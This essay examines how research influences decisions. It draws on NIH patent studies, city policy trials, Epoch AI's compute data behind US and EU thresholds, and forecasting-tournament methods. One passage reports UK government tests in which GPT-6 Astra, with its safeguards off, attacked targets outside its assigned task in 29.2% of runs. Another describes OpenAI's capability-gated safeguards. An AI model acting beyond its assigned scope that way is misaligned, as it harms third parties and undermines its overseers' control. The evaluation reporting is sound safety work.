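Comroe and Dripps's result has also been hard to reproduce. In *Basic Research and Health* (2003), Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason reviewed the original methods and judged them unreliable. They then used citations to trace the research behind advances in intensive care for newborns, and estimated that between 2% and 21% of it was basic. They studied a different field and defined basic research differently, so their estimate doesn't refute the 41%, but it does suggest that the figure depends heavily on who does the counting and how.

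Even a perfect study that traces inventions back to earlier research couldn't give a success rate, because it begins with successes. Suppose a funder pays for 1,000 undirected projects and 100 directed ones, and seven of the undirected projects and three of the directed ones lead to one invention each. Tracing the inventions back would correctly show that 70% of them came from undirected research. But only 0.7% of the undirected projects succeeded, compared with 3% of the directed ones, and a funder deciding what to fund next needs those success rates.

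The Hindsight team did compare its results with spending. The Department of Defense had paid for roughly 60% of the relevant research in the United States, but 95% of the events came from work it had supported directly or indirectly. This still doesn't show that its research was better, since one would expect a military funder to support most of the work behind new weapons and a drug company to support almost none of it, however good its research was.

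### Starting from the research

Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided this problem in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) by starting with the grants. They looked for patents connected to 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, and kept grants with no connected patents in the count.

About 10% of the NIH grants studied led directly to a patent, usually held by the scientists or their university. About 30% produced an article that a later patent cited, often one held by a company with no link to the grant. Counting only direct patents would therefore miss most of the connections between NIH research and inventions.

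Li and her colleagues also compared basic and applied grants and found no systematic difference in how likely patents were to cite the resulting work. This is probably the best evidence in this literature for funding research without a named use. If basic grants had been much less likely to contribute to inventions, a funder who wanted inventions would have had good reason to insist on a practical aim.

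The study compares kinds of focused research, so it doesn't show that aims are irrelevant, and it offers little support for collecting data without a question in mind. Every grant in the study had passed expert review, and even the most basic ones came from an agency whose purpose is to improve health. Applicants also had to explain what question their work would answer.

A citation is also a weak measure of use. Inventors and their lawyers cite papers for legal as well as intellectual reasons, and a company might have made the same invention without the paper it cites. An article can also influence doctors or other scientists without any patent citing it. The share of grants that were useful could therefore be higher or lower than 30%, although that figure does at least cover all the grants, not only the famous ones.

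In both this result and Weiss's interviews, most of the influence researchers could find seems to have passed through other people's knowledge rather than come from direct use. Li and her colleagues could trace that influence because patents list their sources. Officials seldom keep a comparable record of what went into a decision.

### Experiments with mayors and cities

Experiments can show whether information changes what governments do by comparing officials who received it with similar officials who didn't. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, reports two such experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

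In one, they offered mayors and other local officials the results of evaluations of programmes for young children. The officials were willing to give something up to see the results, which is stronger evidence of interest than saying so in an interview. After seeing the results, they also changed their estimates of how well the programmes worked. They valued large studies more than small ones, but on average they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

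In the other, the researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a short session on research about reminder letters for taxpayers. These letters are cheap and simple to send, and studies had shown that they get more people to pay. One to two years later, the researchers asked the municipalities whether they were sending such letters. Learning about the research had raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

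So information alone can change policy, and the effect was large for such a brief session. But most of the informed mayors still didn't adopt the letters, even though the researchers had made it about as easy as possible by picking a policy that cost little, had good evidence behind it and was unlikely to offend many people, and by explaining it to the mayors in person. The session also told the mayors about a specific action and its effects. A session on how quickly the local population was ageing, for example, might have changed their beliefs without changing what they did.

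In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied governments with even better access to evidence. These were 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials with a team of behavioural scientists. Most of the trials tested small changes to the cities' letters and other messages, such as simpler wording. The researchers later checked whether the cities had kept using the new versions.

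The cities had adopted a tested message after only 27% of the trials. Neither the strength of the evidence nor the main characteristics of the city strongly predicted adoption. The best predictor was whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. The adoption rate was 67% when it had, and 12% when the trial had required an entirely new message.

DellaVigna and his colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a yearly letter about unpaid fines has a postage budget and staff to send it, so adopting the better version means changing a template. For a new letter, the city has to find the money and staff after the researchers leave. The cities hadn't assigned existing and new messages at random, so the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways, but the explanation fits the size of the gap.

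This result is more worrying for research than a low adoption rate alone. A city that drops ineffective letters and keeps effective ones is using its trials well, even if it keeps only 27%. But if the results barely affect what a city keeps, the trials have little value to that city, like a study that can't change the regulator's choice. Other cities might still learn from them.

The two papers conflict less than they may seem to. The Brazilian mayors could order the letters themselves, while many of the American trials depended on department staff who might have moved on by the time the results arrived. Good information seems to change action when it reaches someone with the authority to act and a simple way to do so, and its quality matters less than researchers would like.

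### What carries over to AI measurement

These studies didn't examine AI measurement, and laboratory science and policy trials differ from it in ways that affect the comparison. The studies are probably most useful for setting realistic expectations about how often people can name a decision that research affected. If only 7% of officials who generally liked research could describe a specific use of it, a group that compiles AI data shouldn't expect many users to name one either. But a useless dataset would also produce few named decisions, so a short list isn't evidence of hidden influence.

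The results on delivery should also apply to AI research, since they depend on how governments work and not on the subject of the research. An AI figure is more likely to affect policy if an agency already has to produce something that needs it, such as an annual risk assessment or a review of a legal threshold. An official can then replace last year's number with this year's. If using the figure would require a new office or a new law, evidence from the American cities suggests that most governments won't use it, however good it is.

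The evidence from laboratory science applies less well to descriptive research on AI. A discovery about how cells work stays true, and other scientists can build on it for decades. The patents that Li and her colleagues counted often depended on discoveries of this kind. A count of how many chips a company owns is more like the demographic figures that Weiss's officials used for planning, and none of the tracing studies tested whether such figures lead to anything. The transistor's origin in physics is therefore a poor argument for funding AI statistics.

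AI data also ages much faster. Directed basic research in Hindsight took about nine years to reach a weapon, and many school districts took about eight to act on the DARE evaluations. If the training compute of frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, a figure for the largest model will be 25 times too low after two years and almost 400,000 times too low after eight. If an official absorbs such a figure slowly, in the way Weiss describes, it will be badly out of date before she uses it.

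A growth rate in AI data stays useful longer than a current figure, because it can remain roughly right while the figure changes enormously, though researchers have revised the doubling time for training compute more than once. A historical record lasts longest, since the compute used to train AlexNet will be the same in 2040. Slow conceptual use therefore suits general lessons, such as that compute can grow several-fold a year for a decade, but suits current figures badly unless people keep going back to the source for new ones.

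This gives publishers of AI data a reason, which medical researchers mostly lack, to care about dates and updates. A reader can find the current value from a chart that shows its date and links to a live table, but not from a single number in a speech. Such numbers are also the most likely to gradually influence people's thinking without a source attached.

Findings about AI date quickly, but the rapid change that dates them can also make new findings more useful. If most people's picture of AI is two years old, a current figure is more likely to contradict it than it would be in a stable field, and Weiss and Bucuvalas found that officials saw the most use in research that challenged existing policy. Officials still need to get the finding while they can act on it, which is again more likely when decisions are made on a schedule.

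The policy trials also differ from AI measurement in that each one tested an action, so a city that saw good results knew what to do next. Someone who learns that compute has grown fivefold still has to work out what to do about it. I therefore expect a purely descriptive AI finding to change policy directly less often than the session on tax letters did, although the stakes could be much higher when it does.

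Researchers could test this with an experiment. They could brief a random half of a large group of officials on AI trends, ask the whole group a month later what they believe about AI, and compare what the two halves do over the next two years, such as which amendments they propose. They would need about 700 officials to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Brazil. This would be feasible with state legislators in the United States, since there are more than 7,000 of them. The national officials who make the most important decisions about AI are too few for this method, so researchers will probably have to study them through interviews, documents and the occasional statement from an official about where a number came from.

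## What AI trend data has been used for so far

When Filan asked Sevilla which decisions Epoch's work had changed, Sevilla named the setting of compute thresholds, which are legal rules that apply to models trained with more than a stated number of operations. The 2023 US executive order on AI set one at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act set one at 10^25. If Epoch's data determined either number, that would be the strongest example so far of descriptive AI research changing a decision.

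People have also reported using this kind of data in a funder's strategy, a forecasting model, a company's assessment of its own models and a report on German computing capacity. In judging such claims, it helps to ask whether the people who produced the data foresaw the use, whether a document shows it, what would have happened without the data, and whether the decision was a good one. The last question matters because a dataset that led officials to a bad rule would have been better left unused.

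### The American threshold

The executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required companies to notify the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order includes no derivation of that number, which was to apply until the department set its own conditions.

Sevilla suspected that officials had used Epoch's data because the 10^26 threshold fitted so well. He told Filan that no model had reached it, but that companies might plausibly try within a year. According to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story published by KSL, people who had worked on such rules called the threshold an imperfect way to separate the best existing models from a more powerful next generation. Drawing that line required knowing roughly how much compute the best existing models had used.

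But many different estimates would have led to the same threshold. Epoch estimated that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced five weeks after the order, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With compute doubling every 5.2 months, the largest models would pass 10^26 about five months later and 10^27 after almost two years. An official who wanted a round number just above what the largest model had used would therefore choose 10^26 whether she thought that model had used 2 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^25. She could have got an estimate that rough from a rumour. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch itself can draw on leaks and unconfirmed rumours when a company discloses nothing, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4.

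Other groups also have a claim to the credit. A press summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023) describes researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, as "a driving force" behind the order's reporting requirements. It adds that RAND had taken more than $15 million that year from a group financed by a Facebook co-founder. That group, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was also Epoch's main funder. RAND's researchers may have used Epoch's figures, but the summary doesn't mention where the number came from. Various scholars and AI companies had also backed the idea of a threshold in recent years, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024).

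So the fair conclusion is that Epoch's data was available, relevant and possibly used. Without it, the threshold would probably have been the same.

It is harder to say whether 10^26 was a good choice. Its defenders liked that companies can easily calculate a model's training compute, and that existing models, already tested for dangerous abilities, would fall below the line. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told the Associated Press there was general consensus that compute was about the best measure available. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, argued that there was no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said developers were already doing more with smaller models.

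Epoch's own work supports Jernite's objection. Sevilla told Filan that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below both thresholds. Officials who used Epoch's figures on compute but ignored its figures on algorithms would have set a threshold that quickly became outdated.

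Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had set the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP, on his first day back in office, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts. Biden had signed it less than 15 months earlier. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost at least $100 million, but the state's later law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute threshold.

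The Associated Press story also shows how easily people misread these figures. It gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but the order's threshold is the total number of operations used in training. A modern AI chip does roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a company would need about 100 billion of them to reach the threshold in the article.

### How the EU moved from 10^26 to 10^25

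The EU's drafting is better documented. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note dated 28 November, still set the draft threshold at 10^26. A model above it would count as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer could show that it posed no systemic risk. A separate test would have covered any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The draft article gave no reason for choosing 10^26, but the American order had used the same number a month earlier, so the negotiators may have copied it.

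Within two weeks, the threshold had fallen to 10^25. In a set of questions and answers reproduced in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Commission explained that the new threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and "likely" Google's Gemini. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have captured none of them. The negotiators seem to have decided which models the rule should cover and then looked for a number that would cover them.

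OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so that reasoning depends on an estimate, and the Commission didn't name its source. Epoch had an estimate, but so did others, and the negotiators only needed to know whether GPT-4 was above 10^25. The word "likely" was sensible for Gemini Ultra, because Sevilla thought Epoch's estimate could be five times too high, which would put the model at exactly 10^25.

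Three documents do connect Epoch AI with the European Commission. Epoch's *2023 Impact Report* lists consultations and collaborations that year with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but doesn't mention the threshold. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a later set of questions and answers, cites Epoch's estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch's *Funders* lists technical consultations in 2026 for the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.

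Of the three citations, only the one on cost shows what the Commission did with a particular finding. Officials used the finding to explain a number they had already chosen. This helps readers see who the rule affects, since few companies can spend that much on one model, but it doesn't show that Epoch influenced the choice.

The EU threshold still stands. In April 2026, the European Commission's *General FAQ* listed it as one of two ways a model can qualify as having systemic risk. But it now covers a very different set of models. If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since Gemini Ultra, they will reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, roughly 600 times the threshold.

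In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted this problem from the cost of training. He reasoned that few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, France's Mistral. He therefore expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies than it had planned. Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. If computing per dollar grows by 35% a year, Sevilla's figure, the cost of reaching 10^25 more than halves in three years.

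Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. The Commission wants to single out the most advanced models at any given time, and 10^25 FLOP is now much too low for that. But if a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other models, the case for raising the threshold is weaker. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today should be more capable than GPT-4 was, because algorithms have improved. Officials can use data on compute to work out how many models each threshold would cover, but not to choose between these aims.

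The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and the AI Office is monitoring the technology with a possible change in mind. Epoch therefore has a better chance of documented influence than it had in 2023, because the Commission is now responsible for the decision, the growth rate of compute is clearly relevant to it, and officials could state in the act which estimates they relied on.

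### What Epoch's users report

Most of the remaining evidence about Epoch AI comes from its 2025 user survey, from which it selected ten answers to publish. Three of the ten respondents work for organisations on its list of funders and clients: Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind and Stanford's AI Index.

Four of the ten describe a product or analysis in which they used Epoch's work. The others mostly describe citing it, trusting it or learning from it. One safety researcher had an AI model turn Epoch's statistics into flashcards. None describes a decision that Epoch's work changed. Epoch had good reason to print such a story, so its absence is more informative than it would be in a random sample. But Epoch may not have asked about decisions, and some users may be unable to discuss theirs.

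Coefficient Giving's use of the data comes closest to an important decision, because the timelines analysis that Muehlhauser described informs its grantmaking strategy. Epoch could foresee this use, since grantmakers were among its intended readers. Coefficient Giving also funds Epoch. Its grants since June 2022 add up to about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Having spent so much, it has a reason to think the money was well spent, but it also had a reason to check before giving more.

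Without Epoch, Coefficient Giving would still have needed a growth rate for compute. Its staff could have made their own estimate, as OpenAI did in 2018, or commissioned one. OpenAI's estimate was far too high, so a substitute might have been much less accurate than Epoch's, though nobody has shown that it would have led to different grants.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, used the ECI to work out how fast AI software had recently been improving, according to Eli Lifland, one of its researchers. The group then used that rate in a model of when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will develop afterwards.

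A simple calculation shows how much such a parameter can matter. Suppose that advanced AI needs a million times more "effective compute" than today's models, counting both computing power and better software. If computing power grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches that level in 5.1 years. If software improves tenfold a year instead, it takes 3.5 years. The real model is more complicated, but a finding about software progress could plausibly move a forecast by a year or more.

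The forecast may affect many people's decisions, such as which job to take or which law to propose, but each of them will combine it with other information. Lifland's account shows that the ECI was used in an influential kind of analysis. The benefit of that use depends on whether the forecasts are accurate and what their readers do. Without the ECI, his group could have estimated software progress from how much compute successive models needed to reach the same score.

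Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch to work with it on the "Rosetta Stone" paper, which contributes a method more than a set of data. The paper deals with the problem that different models have been run on different tests. Suppose model A has scores on tests 1 and 2, and model B has scores on tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is more capable and by how much, and their other scores then show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. With enough overlaps, a statistical model can place all the models and tests on one scale, even if some of the models have no test in common. Epoch later used this approach to build the ECI.

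Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company was using the approach to understand its internal models, and that this supported a wide variety of decisions. He added that colleagues were trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he didn't yet know whether they would use the result. His caution makes the rest of the statement more believable. The company paid for the work, so it must have foreseen a use. It also has many researchers who could have built something similar, so Epoch probably saved it time rather than giving it a new ability. Shah doesn't identify any of the decisions, so outsiders can't judge them.

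The German compute report, the most ordinary of the four, drew on Epoch's database of computing clusters. Without the database, Fox and his colleagues would have had to collect the figures themselves or make a cruder comparison with other countries. Fox doesn't claim that the report changed the government's plans.

A ready-made database is useful to a small group with a deadline, which can't build its own. But the group then depends on the database's coverage. If companies in one country disclose more about their clusters than companies in another, a ranking could partly reflect that difference in disclosure. An analyst who had collected the data herself would probably know this, while someone who downloads it has to read the documentation to find out.

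### From a tournament to a funding call

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, left a clearer record with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other kinds of events) to estimate the chances of catastrophes over the coming decades. Participants also had to explain their reasons and try to change one another's minds. The groups still disagreed widely about AI at the end.

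Participants in the tournament forecast how AI models would score on existing benchmarks, and their answers implied that models would solve most of those benchmarks within a few years. Participants who expected very different effects from AI still expected similar scores, so even knowing the future scores exactly would have done little to settle their disagreement.

Open Philanthropy then issued a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. The institute says the funder told it that the tournament had contributed to the idea, and the public text of the call cites the tournament. The institute claims only that it "partially inspired" the call, which seems about right. This evidence links a finding to a specific action by an identifiable decision maker. No comparable evidence exists for the American compute threshold.

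Most of the tournament's results were forecasts rather than descriptive research. But the result about cruxes described what people believed and where they disagreed, so it stays useful even if the forecasts were poor. The institute has since found that most forecasters underestimate progress in AI capabilities. This means the old benchmarks were likely to become useless sooner than the participants thought, which strengthened the case for new ones.

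Open Philanthropy might have issued the call without the tournament, because researchers could see for themselves that models were running out of hard tests. The tournament probably helped by suggesting what a better test would need to do. A harder exam of the same kind would address the shortage of hard tests, but to change the mind of someone who doubts AI's importance, a test would have to measure something else, such as whether models can do valuable work on their own.

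The call was probably a good decision, because even very hard tests now last only a short time. Epoch reported in January 2026 that AI models had between them solved only 17 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. This shows that there was a need for harder tests, but it isn't evidence of the quality of the projects that the call funded, because OpenAI, not Open Philanthropy, paid for that tier.

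### Tests with consequences fixed in advance

Some measurements are also designed to inform a specific decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, such as "High" and "Critical", and states which safeguards each level requires. Employees then test new models against the levels to determine which safeguards are needed.

For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version, which OpenAI began to release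 two days later, refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI foresaw the use, documented it and committed in advance to a response. Without testing Astra's hacking abilities, it would have had to rely on its staff's impressions and might have released the model with weaker limits. Early evidence suggests that the limits were sensible. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes trials of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

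The designation restricted access, but the line of models continued. By mid-November, Epoch AI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its own organisation.

This approach has weaknesses that an independent record doesn't. OpenAI chose the levels, ran many of the tests and decided how to respond to the results, and it can rewrite the framework when a level becomes inconvenient. The tests also cover only the dangers that OpenAI listed beforehand. A public record of capabilities lets outsiders check a company's claims and look for problems the company didn't list, although it doesn't oblige anybody to act.

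The US government adopted a similar arrangement in June 2026. An executive order signed by Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for determining which models count as "covered frontier models", with the National Security Agency making the final decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). The order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but they can decline, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Measurement is therefore explicitly tied to a government decision, but that decision has weaker consequences for companies than under the AI Act.

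The new order also reduces the role of public trend data. In 2023, anyone could compare an estimate of training compute with 10^26 and see which models the rule would cover. Because the new benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't check what the threshold is or whether officials applied it consistently. Epoch's figures might still help officials decide which models to test, but the public probably wouldn't find out.

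### The answers side by side

| Use | Foreseen? | Document? | Likely result without the data | Good decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US threshold of 10^26 | Only in general terms | None that names Epoch's data | Same number | Unclear, as it lasted under 15 months |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Only in general terms | Commission cites Epoch on cost, not on the choice | Same number | Depends on the threshold's aim |
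| Coefficient Giving's timelines analysis | Yes | Testimony from a funder | Another estimate, perhaps worse | Unknown |
| AI Futures Project's model | Broadly | Testimony | Another measure of software progress | No single decision |
| Google DeepMind's use of Rosetta Stone | Yes, it commissioned the work | Testimony from a client | Similar method, later | Unknown, as the decisions are private |
| German compute report | Probably not | Testimony | Cruder or slower comparison | No known decision |
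| Call for better benchmarks | Apparently not | The call cites the tournament | Similar call, perhaps later or less focused | Probably |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra | Yes | OpenAI's announcement | Judgement without tests, perhaps weaker limits | Probably |

The Astra case is the best documented, partly because OpenAI planned the use. People who commission a measurement have a reason to record its purpose, which people who come across a useful chart usually lack. Counting only documented uses would therefore overstate the value of commissioned measurement relative to descriptive research that anyone can use. Counting undocumented uses too would overstate the value of descriptive research, because a research group can imagine any number of them.

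The benchmark call is the best evidence in the table that research can be useful even when its authors had no particular decision in view. But it is a single case, and the funder was a philanthropy that already knew the researchers and was interested in forecasting. A similar influence on legislation would be much stronger evidence.

### Dividing the credit

Several groups often supply the same information, and asking what would have happened without one of them can then understate that group's value. Suppose an official needs a rough estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and having one would improve her decision by 100 units. Four groups have published usable estimates, and each estimate has an independent 50% chance of reaching her. The chance that at least one does is about 94%, so the four groups together are worth about 94 units in expectation.

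If one group had never existed, the chance would have been 87.5%. By this test, that group contributed only about 6 units, and the four groups' separate contributions add up to 25. The remaining 69 units belong to the groups jointly. If each group instead claimed the whole benefit, the claims would add up to 375 units, four times what the groups achieved.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. A donor deciding whether to keep one group going, while the other three carry on, should use the 6 units. Someone deciding whether the world needs public estimates of training compute at all should use the 94. Epoch's claim on the compute thresholds looks weak by the first standard, since rumours and other researchers could have supplied a similar number. It looks stronger by the second, because officials couldn't have set any sensible threshold without somebody's estimate.

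Who published first can also matter. If a later estimate copied Epoch's, it would not exist without it, so counting it as an independent source would understate Epoch's contribution. Several estimates of GPT-4 may have drawn on the same leaks. An evaluator would need to trace where each estimate came from, which is tedious but possible because researchers usually show their calculations.

Confidential uses are harder to assess. The Forecasting Research Institute says that much of its influence on particular decision makers isn't public, including work on AI companies' safety policies. Epoch normally publishes its results but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Such claims may well be true, but outsiders should give them less weight than a citation in a published decision. A funder could ask an independent evaluator to interview the officials privately and report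 only how many of them named a choice that the research had changed.

The easiest improvement would be to ask users, before they see a new figure, what they plan to do and which result would change their plans. This would separate the users who changed course from those who would have acted the same way anyway. Asking for testimonials a year later can't do that reliably.

### What Epoch expected in 2022

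Grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers have all used Epoch's work since 2022, much as Epoch predicted that year.

Epoch's 2023 report shows that officials wanted its information, but it doesn't describe any policy that changed, even though its summary claims "a direct impact on government policies". Epoch consulted for the UK's science and technology department, which discussed Epoch's work in a government paper on frontier AI. Epoch also gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry.

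Epoch's existing database also let it analyse the American order within weeks of its release. The order had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and Epoch found one protein model that exceeded it. Epoch also found that the order was ambiguous about models trained on mixed data or adapted to biology later. An official revising the rule could have used both findings, but Trump withdrew the order before anyone had shown that either finding had influenced it.

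The 2025 report describes more contact with policymakers, including briefings for British officials and members of the US Congress. It also shows demand from groups outside the three named in 2022. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the energy industry, commissioned a report on the electricity needed for AI training. Bridgewater, an investment firm, paid for consultations, and the investor Sequoia paid for research on how far it is possible to scale reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results.

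These clients had alternatives, and Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so their payments are better evidence of usefulness than praise in a survey. But an investor who asks how far a training method will scale presumably has an investment in mind. The sales show that Epoch's expertise is valuable to people who face decisions. That expertise grew out of a database that Sevilla and Villalobos started without any such client.

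## Measures of progress that do not depend on a decision

Few people can name a decision that Epoch's work changed, but a research group can find out whether its work is improving without tracing decisions. It can check whether extrapolations from its data come true, how far its findings would shift people's views on a larger question, whether it corrects its errors, who builds on its data, and how much of the field the data covers. These are easier to observe than an official's reasons for a decision, but a group can do well on any of them while its work is of little use.

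### Accuracy

A group can measure accuracy by writing down what its data implies about the future and later checking how far off those predictions were. For yes-or-no events, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

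For a quantity such as the ECI, one can extend the past trend and compare it with the later value. In Epoch's data to December 2025, the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so extending that trend for 13 months gives about 166. In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The earlier pace of about 8 points a year would have led to 159, so the faster pace seems to have lasted.

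This test is fairly easy to pass, because the first four of those months were already in Epoch's data, and anyone doing the calculation today can pick a starting model that gives a good result. A forecast published in advance would be better evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute keeps such a record for people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI specialists and superforecasters how AI will develop. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both groups also underestimated progress in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Models reached it in July 2025.

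The institute has seen cases where forecasters did not underestimate how much AI helps people do a task. It considers the evidence on adoption and social effects less clear.

A record of past forecasting errors lets readers correct the next forecast. If a panel has predicted gains of 10 points on average and models have gained 20, a reader can double the panel's next prediction. This works only while the bias stays the same. Panel members who have seen their record may already have raised their forecasts, and doubling those would correct the same bias twice.

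Readers can also use the record to decide whom to trust, but only slowly. The specialists forecast the Olympiad result more accurately than the superforecasters did, but one event can't show which group forecasts better in general. Even ten benchmarks may not be enough, because one unexpectedly good model can beat the forecasts on all ten.

The record may matter most for forecasts that nobody can score soon. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert puts the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. If the same people keep underestimating benchmark scores, that is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect an earlier date. The institute's definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and someone who underestimates test scores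 could still be right about how long the rest will take.

Accurate short-run forecasts can also give false confidence about the long run. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's time horizons, fits four statistical models to the same data. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

Suppose one forecaster thinks the time horizon will double every four months, and another thinks the first doubling will take four months and each later one will take 10% less time than the one before. Their predictions for when the third doubling will be complete differ by only about five weeks, a gap that METR's measurements are probably too rough to detect. For the tenth doubling, their predictions differ by 14 months.

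An accurate forecast is evidence that the data captured a real pattern and that the pattern held for the period tested. A wrong forecast is harder to interpret. If a new law or a chip shortage stopped growth in training compute next year, a forecast of continued growth would be wrong, but Epoch's record of past growth would still be correct.

### Movement of belief

A finding can be accurate without changing anyone's view of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has a method, called conditional trees, for measuring how much findings change people's views. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

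Researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. They usually did this for three successive dates, producing a tree of events with probabilities on its branches. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. To encourage good ideas, they promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

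Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist. The same eight spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 specialists each answered a random few. The superforecasters eventually rated 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

To score a question c, McCaslin and colleagues measure how far each possible answer would move a person's probability of the larger event U, and weight each move by how likely the person thinks that answer is:

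informativeness = P(c) · D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no event whose probability moves from p to q, it is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who is already almost certain about U can't learn much about it from any question. The researchers therefore divide the result by the most that person could learn, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the person's current probability of U. The final score is the average share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

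For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. If that happened, this person's probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't, the probability would have to fall to about 0.05% for the numbers to be consistent. The formula gives 0.0020, compared with a maximum of 0.0079, so learning the answer would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty.

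The scores below include the best and worst questions for each group.

| Question, with the date by which it resolves | Where it came from | Superforecasters' average | Specialists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million unintended deaths and the response is ineffective (2050) | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money (2030) | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
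| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| AI investment is high, but safety looks poor (2070) | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend (2070) | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the test in a well-known bet about imitating humans (2030) | Forecasting site | 0.27% | 0.15% |
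| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own (2030) | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |
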